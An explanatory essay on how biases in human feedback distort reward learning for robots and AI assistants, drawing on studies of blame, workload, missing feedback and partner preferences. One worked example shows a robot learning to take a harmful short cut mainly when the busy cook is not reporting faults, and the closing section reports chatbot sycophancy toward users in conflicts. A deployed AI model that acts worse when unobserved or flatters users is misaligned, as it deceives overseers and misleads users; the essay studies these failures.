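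The students were biased in favor of their partners as well as themselves. After deciding that the team had earned its good results, they became reluctant to switch partners, even when they could have got a better one. The economic theory in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021) predicts almost the opposite. In that theory, overconfident people blame outside factors too much when they fail, so they become dissatisfied with their surroundings too easily and keep trying new ones. The two results may fit together if people treat a partner as part of "us" and a machine as part of the surroundings. A cook who saw a robot as a partner would keep a poor one too long, while a cook who saw it as part of the surroundings would send back a good one.

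The experiments that measured blame of machines used different tasks and scales, and most had small samples. The treasure hunt experiment with invented rankings found no significant overall shift in either direction. Culture may also matter. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, which had only Japanese participants, cites earlier findings that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failure, and warns that people elsewhere might blame the robot more. That fits the small bias that Mezulis and colleagues found in Asian samples.

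### Responsibility for a discriminatory loan

Study 4 of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful experiment for comparing participants with observers. In it, 601 people imagined a two-member team that processed loan applications for a bank. After complaints about discrimination, an internal audit found the team responsible. The story did not specify which member had made the mistake.

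Half the people read "You are teamed up with...", and the other half read about someone called Jo. The teammate was either an AI system or a human colleague. People then used three sliders to divide responsibility between the two members. This is the average share, out of 100, that they placed on "you" or Jo:

| Who is in the team | Teammate is an AI | Teammate is a human colleague |
|---|---|---|
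| You | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of judging oneself. People assigned themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they assigned Jo when the teammate was an AI, and 9.8 points less when it was a colleague. Chance could easily explain the gap between these two differences, so people reduced their own responsibility about as much beside an AI as beside a person. Nyilasy and colleagues link this to the actor-observer asymmetry. Self-protection is the more likely explanation, given what the meta-analysis found about that asymmetry, but the study included no successes, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

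People in both positions held the human more responsible when an AI replaced the colleague. The human's share rose by 10.3 points for "you" and by 9.0 for Jo.

The AI received the rest of the blame, which was 44.4 when people judged themselves and 35.9 when they judged Jo. Participants therefore blamed the AI more than observers did, as self-serving attribution predicts, but still less than they blamed themselves. A designer who only compared participants with observers would conclude that participants are unfair to the AI, but would conclude that they are too kind to it from the participants' ratings alone.

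An even split isn't a perfect standard here either. Jo's share was 55.1 when the teammate was an equally blameless "Employee 2", perhaps because Jo had a name and was the focus of the story. The share people took for themselves also varied between experiments. In Study 1, which used a single slider, it was 47.8 when working with an AI and 40.8 with a colleague. In Study 3, where the team had lent borrowers more than they could repay, it was 58.9 with an AI and 48.5 with a colleague. Working with an AI consistently increased the share people took, but didn't always bring it above half.

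Nyilasy and colleagues think a human looks more responsible when their teammate is an AI because people see the AI as having less freedom to act, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In their Study 2, 602 people judged other people's teams and saw the human as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI. Differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. This doesn't prove that perceived autonomy caused the effect, because the experimenters did not vary autonomy itself, and people answered both sets of questions on similar sliders within a few minutes. Study 4 tested whether people excuse an AI because it lacks a mind. People rated the AI as having less of a mind, but those ratings did not explain how they divided the blame.

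All of these people only imagined the team. They had no job to lose, no memory of having skipped a check and no record of what the AI had done, and accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan had no consequences for them. Self-protection might well be stronger in a real bank. The results in sport were real, but that evidence doesn't settle the question because the teammates were people.

Observers sometimes blame the AI more than the person. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a written case involving a user and an AI, and gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4, compared with 45.0 for the user. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome, and that the outcome was less likely to have happened without the AI than without the user. They rated the two separately, so a high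 blame rating for one did not require a low rating for the other. A "user" may also sound less responsible than a bank employee whose job is to approve loans.

Expectations also seem to affect blame. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) gave 48 people written cases about an analyst working with an AI. The more someone believed that automation works perfectly, the less they blamed the analyst and the more they blamed the AI. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the researchers measured people's beliefs instead of assigning them. But it suggests that a company that advertises a flawless robot will get harsher ratings for the same mistakes.

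### Standing in the robot's way

People can also misjudge a partner because they don't notice how their own actions affected it. If the cook leaves containers around the shared workspace, the robot has to move its arm slowly to avoid them. The cook notices only that the robot is slow, but someone watching the video can see that the clutter is slowing it down.

*When Collaboration Falters, Insensitivity to How Our Actions Affect Others* reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate and then evaluated themselves and each other. The researchers compared several mathematical models of the evaluations. In the best ones, people judged their partner by how much they had gained from the partner, and themselves by how much the partner had gained from them. This would be fair if they gave both gains the same weight.

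People rated themselves too favourably, most of all in pairs where both partners often refused to cooperate. Those with the largest bias gave the least weight to their partner's gains when they judged themselves. They knew how much their partner had harmed them, but took less account of how much they had harmed their partner. They also tended to earn less, so the bias was bad for them too.

The partners in this experiment were human. A robot's losses are probably even easier to overlook, because a robot arm just takes longer when its partner makes the task harder, whereas a person would usually complain. Overlooking those losses would also teach the robot something harmful. If the cook marks the robot down for slowness whenever the table is cluttered, a reward fitted to those ratings favours moving fast through clutter, and the robot learns to hurry where it is most likely to knock something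 over.

An observer has an advantage in assigning credit and blame, partly from having no pride at stake and partly from seeing the whole table while the cook is looking at the pizza. To separate these two explanations, an experimenter could show cooks a replay and ask them to rate the robot again. If they still blamed the robot for the clutter, inattention couldn't fully explain their ratings.

### A charge for joining in

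To see how biased credit affects a trained robot, suppose a pizzeria gets a catering order too large for the cook to manage alone. They take the order only if the robot helps. Delivering on time is worth +1, delivering late is worth −1, and turning the order down is worth 0. The chance of being on time is 55%, so taking the order is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, and they should take it.

The program learns from the cook's ratings of the robot, and the cook gives the robot 40% of the credit for a success and 60% of the blame for a failure. For joining, the robot earns on average:

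0.55 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.22 − 0.27 = −0.05

With an even split of credit and blame, it would earn:

0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275 − 0.225 = +0.05

Staying out earns 0, so the robot learns from the biased reward to stay out of an order worth taking. With the weak training penalty of λ = 0.1 from earlier examples, a robot that started by joining half the time would end up joining 38% of the time instead of 62%.

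More generally, if the robot gets a share c of the credit and b of the blame, joining pays only when the chance of success is above b/(b + c). For this cook that is 60%. The bias can also go the other way, as it did in the desert survival problem, and then the robot becomes too eager:

| How the cook treats the robot | Average reward at a 45% chance of success | Average reward at a 55% chance of success | Robot joins when the chance is above |
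|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of credit, 60% of blame | −0.15 | −0.05 | 60% |
| Half of each | −0.05 | +0.05 | 50% |
| 60% of credit, 40% of blame | +0.05 | +0.15 | 40% |

When an order has a 45% chance of success, the pizzeria loses 0.10 points on average. It loses a full point for each failure, but a robot whose cook excuses it loses only 0.4, so the robot is still rewarded on average for joining. A robot that trains with such cooks will therefore volunteer for orders it is likely to spoil.

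In both cases, the bias shifts the rating by a fixed 0.10 whenever the robot takes part, however it does so. Suppose a second way of working would raise the chance of success from 55% to 65%. The blaming cook's rating would rise from −0.05 to 0.05, and an even-handed cook's from 0.05 to 0.15. Both rise by 0.10, so a biased cook's ratings still give the correct difference between two ways of helping, as long as the cook divides credit and blame the same way for each. The bias does harm when the robot chooses between acting and holding back, such as when deciding whether to offer help, speak up or reach for a container.

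The 40/60 split is more uneven than the evidence supports. In the foraging game, the share of credit people gave themselves exceeded their share of blame by 0.081. If those shares were centred on an even split, the partner got about 46% of the credit and 54% of the blame. A robot in the partner's place would then wrongly avoid only tasks with a chance of success between 50% and 54%.

The loan experiment suggests an error in the other direction. Nobody measured how much credit people gave the AI for successes. If they gave it half, the 44.4% of the blame it got from participants would train it to join in whenever the chance of success was above 47%. The 35.9% it got from observers would lower that threshold to 42%. On those assumptions, both groups would train an AI that is too willing to join in, and the observers' ratings would be worse.

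Even a fair split of credit and blame can teach the robot the wrong behavior. Suppose the cook takes on the catering order whether or not the robot helps, and delivers it on time 20% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. Help improves the average result from −0.60 to −0.10. But the robot receives half of that result, −0.05, for helping and 0 for standing aside, so it learns to stand aside when the cook most needs help.

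The robot should get credit for the difference it made. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) propose calculating responsibility from a causal model of how each party's actions lead to the outcome, instead of relying on people's judgments of blame. The calculation is based on what would have happened if the person or the AI had acted differently, and on what each of them should have known at the time. They object that some existing methods put too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome, which in the catering example would again penalise the robot for helping. The drawback is that somebody has to build the causal model, which for the late pizza would have to include how likely the cook was to reach for the pepperoni if the cheese had arrived on time.

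## Workload, timing and delayed results

Participants who give feedback while they work are doing two jobs at once. A cook in the middle of a rush has little attention to spare for working out who caused a late pizza, or for pressing feedback buttons. For this reason, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback as a secondary task and calls for more research on the mental load it adds.

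The second job can change the cook's feedback in three ways. The cook may pick the worse option more often, which makes their judgments noisier. They may give simpler judgments that leave out something they know. Or they may give no judgment at all. A program can cope with noise fairly well if it accounts for it, but simpler and missing judgments can push the learned reward in one direction.

### Noisier choices

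Psychologists have tested the first effect by having people keep track of a stream of items in memory while they chose between gambles, chose between money now or later, and played games with another player. In all three, the load mostly made people less consistent and did little to change what they preferred. In the preference model, this would mean that the busy cook's rewards stay the same and β falls. But other experiments have found that load makes people more cautious about risk, or less, so this isn't settled.

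This causes errors if a program assumes the same β all evening. Suppose the cook prefers neatly stacked boxes before opening time and cheese over mushrooms at seven o'clock, each by 1 point. The cook's β is 2 in quiet periods and 0.5 in a rush, so they choose the option they prefer 88% of the time before opening and 62% of the time at seven. A program that assumes β = 1 will estimate a gap of 2 points for the boxes and 0.5 for the cheese. It will conclude that the cook cares four times as much about the boxes, so a robot that can't attend to both will neglect the cheese.

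One answer is to let β vary from one judgment to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a systematic error of reasoning influenced the judgment. The threshold θ sets how suspicious a judgment must be before it loses weight, and k sets how sharply the weight then drops. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgment with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When the program has no opinion yet about two options, a judgment's pull on the fitted reward is proportional to its β, so the suspicious judgment counts for about a twentieth as much.

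Horter and colleagues tested this on quiz questions designed to trip people up, with labels that favoured the tempting wrong answer three times out of four. Models trained with their method chose the right answer more often than models trained the ordinary way. But the researchers had assigned the labels themselves, so the test didn't involve real people who were busy. The language model also looked at which answer the rater had chosen, so it was partly judging which answer was right. That works for a logic puzzle, but a language model can't determine a person's preferences this way, such as whether the cook really wanted mushrooms.

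A designer could set β by workload instead, such as by the number of open orders. This would correct the error with the boxes if the designer knew how much β falls as workload rises. But Horter and colleagues warn that giving less weight to every judgment made in a difficult situation also discards the good ones. In the kitchen, the program would learn most slowly about the rush, when the cook most needs the robot's help.

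### Judging without the circumstances

A cook who marks the robot down for slowness may not have noticed that their own containers are in its way. A classic experiment on people suggests that a busy cook might notice them and still blame the robot. In *On Cognitive Busyness* (Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, 1988), 47 students watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. For half the students, the subtitles on those five clips said she was discussing embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies. The other half saw dull topics, such as world travel.

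People may look anxious because they are discussing an embarrassing topic. Among students who only had to judge the woman's personality, those who thought she was discussing embarrassing topics rated her 2.52 points less anxious on a 13-point scale than those who thought she was discussing travel. Other students also had to memorise the topics as they watched, and for them the difference was only 0.40 points, which could easily be chance. They remembered the topics better than the students with one task, but didn't allow for them when judging her.

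Gilbert and colleagues' explanation is that people first identify what someone is doing, then infer what the person is like, and finally correct that inference for the circumstances. The first two steps take little effort, but the correction takes a lot, so a second task disrupts it first. In another experiment, the students listened to a man read a political speech he had been made to write. The extra load was closer to the cook's, because it came from preparing their own next action. The busy students again failed to allow for the circumstances.

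None of these students took part in the events they judged. Gilbert and colleagues considered putting some of them into the conversation, but decided against it because those students would also have had more at stake. The experiments therefore separate the effect of workload from other differences between participants and observers. The experiments were small, and it's uncertain how far people judge robots the way they judge each other. Still, a robot slowed by clutter is a similar case, and the cook is likely to misjudge it in the same direction.

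Busy people also seem to drop demanding rules before easy ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by regret, but those people didn't carry the rule over to a new game, possibly because of the strain. They had agreed with it more than others agreed with the simpler rule of adding up returns. On a busy day, a cook who would otherwise judge the robot's decisions may judge only what just happened.

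A busy cook may be able to correct a judgment by thinking again after closing time. In *Thinking Backward*, Gilbert and Osborne (1989) repeated the experiment with 40 new students, some of whom had to hold an eight-digit number in memory. These busy students again ignored the topics. They then stopped rehearsing the number, spent five minutes writing about what kind of person the woman was, and rated her again. This time their ratings matched the first ratings of students who had never been busy.

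But the students corrected their first impression only if they thought about the woman again. Having a free mind wasn't enough. They also failed to correct later conclusions they had based on that impression. In the kitchen, a cook might decide at 6:52 that the robot is slow, then take an ambiguous pause at 7:30 as further proof. Thinking again about what happened at 6:52 could correct the first judgment and leave the second in place.

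If the cook waits until closing time to give the rating, outcome bias can also affect it, because by then the cook knows the order went out late. An observer can avoid both the workload and the bias by watching a clip that stops at 6:52.

### Faults that nobody reports

Missing feedback can do more damage than noisy feedback, because a program may treat silence as approval. Suppose a cook reports 80% of a robot's faults in quiet periods but only 30% during a rush. If the robot makes ten faults in each period, the record will show, on average, eight from the quiet period and three from the rush, so the robot will look much better when the work is hardest. Even if it made 26 faults in the rush, the record would still show fewer, on average, than in the quiet period.

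A robot can learn from this. Suppose a short cut always causes a fault, such as leaving a tub where the cook will trip on it. The fault counts as −1 for the cook, and the time saved counts as +0.5. The program measures that time with a clock, so the cook doesn't need to report it. The total is −0.5, so the robot should never take the short cut.

| | Quiet period | Rush |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the robot makes | 10 | 10 |
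| Faults the cook reports | 8 | 3 |
| True value of the short cut | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Average reward the program records | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |

Suppose the robot can tell how busy the kitchen is and initially takes the short cut half the time. After training with the weak penalty from the earlier examples (λ = 0.1), it takes the short cut 5% of the time in quiet periods and 88% of the time in a rush. The feedback rewards the robot for taking the short cut when the cook isn't looking, although nobody explicitly taught it to.

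Some training methods treat silence as no information. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes one that leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback. This is safer than counting silence as praise, but it wouldn't help here, because the AI is still rewarded for speed when the complaint doesn't arrive.

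The percentages in this example are invented, but some people do give no feedback at all. In an experiment by Coroiu and colleagues on feedback to a robot, 4 of the 48 people who completed it never gave any, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A company that trains a robot on its customers' button presses also leaves out people who never press a button, possibly without noticing.

### Asking people or waiting for them to speak

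When people don't give feedback, the obvious remedy is to ask for it. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two approaches with the remaining 44 people, recruited from their own institute. In virtual reality, each person sorted crates of objects by colour while a humanoid robot brought new crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt. The robot's path crossed those of two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the humanoid robot kept "sufficient distance" from them and the other robots.

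One group could open the feedback screen whenever they liked. The other group saw it automatically after every third crate the robot took to the belt. At the end, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

| | Prompted | Chose the moment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 23 |
| Feedback items per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of feedback that was positive | 93% | 78% |

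Prompting produced more feedback but fewer complaints. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 thumbs-down per prompted person, compared with 1.2 for those who chose when to give feedback. This matters because researchers tend to count feedback. The 20 earlier studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed focused more on the number of feedback items than on whether they were correct or well timed.

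Self-chosen feedback also matched people's sense of safety better. In the fitted model, a one-unit rise in the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 among people who chose when to give feedback, but by only 1.07 among people who were prompted. Prompted feedback was therefore almost no guide to whether people had felt safe. The difference between the groups is credibly above zero, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few people.

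The safety score describes the whole session, so this result means that people who felt unsafe overall gave a larger share of thumbs-downs, not that each thumbs-down marked a dangerous moment. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that self-chosen feedback was also more sensitive to how close the robot came to hitting the person, but their estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. Near misses were associated with fewer thumbs-ups in the prompted group and made almost no difference in the self-chosen group. Neither pattern is clear enough to rely on.

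The design may also have put prompting at a disadvantage. The prompt appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when participants were likely to be pleased with it. The question was easy to answer with yes, because the robots always stopped before they collided, and in that sense the distance was always sufficient. Prompts after a close pass, or at random moments, might have drawn more complaints.

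Measured workload did not credibly differ between the groups, and neither did the time people spent on each prompt. The experiment compared two ways of collecting feedback from people who all had the same crates to sort, so it did not test whether workload affects feedback. The estimate is also imprecise enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction. Because there was no group of observers, the experiment can't show whether someone watching a recording would have noticed problems that prompted people did not report.

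In the pizza kitchen, a cook who presses a button unprompted is probably pointing out something that matters, but the number of presses doesn't measure how often such things happen. Prompting the cook at random moments would give a fairer sample of the evening, if the cook answers with any care.

### Late reactions and late results

Feedback also has to be credited to the right action. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's reaction at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions before a trainer pressed a button. Their method assigns feedback to what the robot was doing a fixed number of steps earlier, and gives decreasing credit to the steps before that. With a decay of 0.9 per step, for example, an action ten steps further back receives about a third as much credit.

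A program can assume a fixed delay between an action and the trainer's feedback if the trainer has no other task. A cook who has to put down a ladle first may take five seconds to respond, and by then the robot will have made 150 decisions. If the delay varies with workload, the program will often assign feedback to the wrong action, especially when the cook is rushed. An observer can pause the recording and mark the exact moment the feedback applies to.

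Quick reactions don't help when the result arrives late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each of 26 players commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Once a minute the advisers suggested how many aircraft to send to each side, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. The game showed a final score after at most seven minutes and displayed every negative score as zero.

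Neither adviser was perfect, so players could do better by overruling them at the right times. Scores were highest when players sent their defenders late and a few at a time, while the timing of the attack seemed to matter less. After a bad game, however, players often kept the same defence and held back their attack, and after heavy losses they tended to become more cautious overall. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong adviser and corrected their attack when they should have corrected their defence.

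The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is rather weak. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next. After every game, they also asked players how much they trusted each adviser, but they did not analyse the answers. They judged players against a sequence of suggestions that many players never saw, because the suggestions changed as soon as a player did something different.

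The main statistical test is supposed to show that players switched from early to late attacks after bad games, but its published coefficients match a count that includes players who didn't switch. The count covers 27 pairs of consecutive games in which the defence stayed the same. In the first game of each pair, 11 of the 15 early attacks ended badly, compared with 2 of the 12 late ones. Attacking later therefore looks like a sensible lesson, although the games also differed in difficulty.

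If players do misplace blame like this, pride can't be the whole explanation, since both advisers were machines and blaming one instead of the other didn't make the player look any better. The same thing could happen in a kitchen where one AI schedules orders and another controls a robot arm that fetches ingredients. A cook who only learns at 7:10 that the pizza is late might give the arm a low rating for the scheduler's mistake, because the arm is the one they can see. An observer with a full record could trace the delay back minute by minute, but someone would have to pay for the observer's time.

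### The observer's effort

Observers also try to save effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Each worker checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had errors. Half the workers only had to mark incorrect figures, while the other half also had to type the correct ones.

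The extra effort of typing made workers more reluctant to say "incorrect", so they flagged fewer figures and let more errors through. They also raised fewer false alarms, so overall they were slightly more accurate than the other workers, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

That reluctance introduces a systematic error into reward learning. A tired rater gives noisier answers when approval and criticism take equal effort, but approves more often when criticism takes more. Designers can easily cause this by accident, for instance by making a thumbs-down button open a form for describing what the robot should have done. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and a different group correct it.

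Half the workers could win a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and they did no better than the other half. The £0.75 bonus was small, but some errors were probably too hard for the workers anyway. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Seeing three errors at the start didn't make workers more watchful later. Workers' existing views of AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied, and those who were sceptical caught more errors.

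The whole task took about nine minutes, so it provides little evidence about an annotator in the sixth hour of a shift. Beck and colleagues suspect that typing corrections would put people off more as they got tired.

### The last robot and the next one

Another problem with rating many robots in a row is that people judge each one against the one before it. For *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 online workers for six experiments with AI players of old Atari video games. Each worker rated two videos. The second always showed a middling player, and the first showed a weak, middling or strong one.

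Ramesh and colleagues found a contrast effect in all three games they tested. Workers rated the same middling player higher after a weak one and lower after a strong one. Going by the reported statistics, a randomly chosen worker who had seen a weak player first would give a higher rating than one who had seen a middling player first about two times in three, counting ties as half. Without the effect, it would be one in two. In Pong, showing workers the score didn't remove the effect, though it disappeared, or became too small to detect, when the second player was nearly as good as the strong one.

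When an annotator sees clips in random order, contrast with earlier clips makes the ratings too generous about as often as too harsh, so it mostly adds noise. A cook who works with one robot for months sees it improve and may come to expect more of it. The cook could then give a thumbs-down in June to a fetch that would have got a thumbs-up in March.

To estimate the damage, Ramesh and colleagues trained AI players with simulated trainers whose rewards shrank as the player's best score rose. Performance fell by up to 98%, but the simulated trainers were much more extreme than the workers, and the result depended on how the rewards shrank. In all four games, players did better than with constant rewards when the trainer cut rewards only once, halfway through, and in proportion to the best score. The worst results came mostly from trainers that changed their standard at every new high score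 or cut their rewards very steeply.

Raising the standard as performance improves may also be good teaching. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the passable route, and workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

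MacGlashan and colleagues think these workers were judging the dog's step against its usual behaviour. Suppose a robot can take three actions, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If it nearly always takes the first, the second is 1 point better than usual and deserves praise. If it nearly always takes the third, the second is 1 point worse than usual and deserves criticism. A training method designed for this kind of feedback can learn from both the praise and the criticism, but one designed for fixed scores will treat them as contradictory.

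By the same reasoning, silence may be harmless. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. They may be tired, or they may see no need to praise something the robot now does every time, since it would learn nothing new from the praise. The program can't tell which reason applies from silence alone.

A participant can give relative feedback well because the cook knows how the robot usually performs. An annotator who sees one clip from each of fifty robots doesn't know how each one usually performs, and has to judge each fetch against a general idea of a good one. If a program pools their ratings, the cook's thumbs-down for a fetch that was only worse than usual will count the same as the annotator's thumbs-down for a bad one.

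## What people prefer in a partner and what makes the team succeed

A cook who sees everything a robot does and has plenty of time to judge it fairly could still give the best rating to a robot that gets fewer pizzas out than another, because people care about how the work goes as well as the result. The cook may dislike a robot that keeps reaching across them to grab the cheese first, even on a night when every order leaves on time.

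More careful rating won't solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide whether the robot should aim for what the cook likes.

### A kitchen game in which liking and score agreed

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reported an early and fairly reassuring result. In its experiment, 114 people played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver as much tomato soup as they can. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds with several AI partners and, after every two rounds, said which of the last two they preferred.

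The AI partner that delivered the most soup with people was also the one they liked best. Strouse and colleagues had trained it alongside many other AI players, including half-trained and untrained ones, so it had learned to cope with partners that behave oddly. In most of the kitchens it kept moving more than the other AIs, which suggests it collided less often. One player noticed that some partners walked around them, while others got "stuck" until the player moved.

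In one case, people's preferences didn't match the number of deliveries. Two of the other partners delivered about the same amount of soup with people, but people clearly preferred the one that had trained with an AI imitation of human play. Players evidently cared about something besides the number of deliveries.

How much people liked a partner mostly agreed with the team's score, probably because a partner who blocks the way in a cramped kitchen is annoying and also reduces the number of deliveries. Liking and score should differ when a partner's annoying behaviour earns points.

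### A partner that takes your targets

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, built a game in which a person and an AI each steered a marker around a circular area to catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. The goal was to get the highest team score. A target disappeared once either player caught it, so the AI could score by taking a target that the person was already heading for, which wasted the person's trip.

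The researchers wrote five AI players, or agents, with the same basic planning method but different manners. Each of 287 people played three-minute rounds with two of the agents and chose the one they preferred. They did this once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. The percentages show how often people chose each agent over whichever other agent they had played with:

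| Agent | How it treated the person | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignored what the person was doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, and stayed in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, and paused between targets for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
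| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, and went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent caught the most points itself, and people caught the fewest when they played with it. With five targets, its teams had the highest total, just ahead of Omit's. With 15, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though that could be chance. Omit's considerate behavior therefore barely lowered team scores, and people liked it far better. A designer who looked only at team scores would have had no reason to prefer Omit.

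With five targets, Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent, although its teams scored less than Omit's. With 15 targets, people's own scores were highest with Bottom-Feeder, but they rated it the least competent of the five agents, and only 16% of those who had also played with Omit preferred it. People seem willing to give up some points for a considerate partner, but less willing when the partner is obviously wasting its time.

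Mayer and colleagues used a form of the Bradley-Terry rule to work out what predicted people's choices. Neither the person's score nor the AI's had a clear effect. People tended to reject agents whose scores were far from their own, especially when the AI was ahead. When targets were scarce, they also rejected agents that took targets the person was pursuing. The researchers conclude that people want a partner that leaves them room to contribute.

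Equal scores can't fully explain people's preferences, though. Mayer and colleagues designed the Delay agent to narrow the gap by slowing down to the person's pace, and with five targets, people scored higher with it than with any other agent. But 77% of those who compared it with Omit, which never paused, preferred Omit. Perhaps people want room to contribute but don't enjoy waiting for a partner that is holding back.

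People's answers to a questionnaire predicted their choices correctly over 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the scores and other recorded measures. With five targets, the best predictors were whether the agent felt like a teammate and whether it played in a similar style. With 15, the best predictor was whether it was fun. But people filled in the questionnaire just before they chose, so this could partly be a halo effect.

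Training could greatly amplify small preferences like these. Of the people who tried both Bottom-Feeder and Omit with five targets, 56% preferred Bottom-Feeder. Only about 29 people made each comparison, so the true split could easily be even. If an AI starts out playing each way half the time, training it on a reward that fits those choices, with the weak penalty of λ = 0.1 from earlier examples, would make it play like Bottom-Feeder 92% of the time. The team would then lose points because of a preference that people may not have.

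### Good scores and questionable moves in Hanabi

The players in Mayer and colleagues' game earned $5 whatever they scored, so they could ignore the points without losing money. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tied pay to the score in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints from their partner to play cards in the right order. The team scores between 0 and 25, and each person earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score.

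Each of the 241 participants played with two of eight bots, four games with each. The researchers treated the first game with each bot as practice. After playing with a bot, participants rated it on six statements about teamwork, such as whether they trusted it, could predict it and felt it understood their intentions.

Even with money at stake, the score predicted the teamwork rating only weakly. The correlation was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out a bot that played at random. At 0.20, if the data roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two games gets the higher rating about 56% of the time. Ten more points in the game were associated with about two more points on the 35-point teamwork scale.

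People can still like skilled partners. The most popular bots included a family that scored very well when playing with copies of themselves. But people gave low ratings to the two other bots that played best with a mixed group of AIs. A developer who tests a robot only with simulated cooks could therefore pick one that real cooks dislike.

Siu and colleagues suspected that people react badly to moves that look irrational, such as throwing away a card known to be playable. They estimate that the teamwork rating would drop by nine points for each percentage-point rise in such discards. Apart from the random bot, however, no bot made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves in tests with other AIs, so the differences between these bots would account for at most four or five points. The discards also correlated with the rating no more strongly than the score did, and the seven remaining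 bots differed in many other ways.

Better evidence comes from a button that people could press when their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the bot played a card, 43% followed the play of a card already known to be unplayable. Of those that came after a discard, 13% followed the discard of a card known to be playable. Some of the other presses may have followed good moves that the person didn't understand.

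For moves that only look bad, Siu and colleagues suggest either training the AI not to make them or explaining them to the person beforehand. Training the AI to avoid them would make it more popular but somewhat worse at the game. The robot that sorts tubs on the cook's table so that the cook can see it working has the same fault. If there is time to explain the moves, the AI doesn't have to play worse.

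Mayer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred partners they could predict, but in Hanabi, bots that used a wider variety of actions got better ratings when the random bot was excluded. A bot that discards on every turn, for example, is completely predictable but doesn't help its partner. Siu and colleagues think people might prefer a repetitive partner in manufacturing. A cook who makes the same pizza all evening might also prefer one.

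Outsiders didn't rate the games in any of these three experiments, so the experiments compare participants' preferences only with scores. An observer who judged by the final score would have rated Ignorant and Omit about the same. One who watched the whole round might have noticed the AI stealing targets, but wouldn't have felt crowded by it.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Anyone can check the score in these games, but there is no score when people ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, so it is hard to tell a good answer from one that pleases them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much.

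Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared AI advice on personal conflicts with outside judgments. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The top-voted comment on each post said the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models, all now outdated, sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

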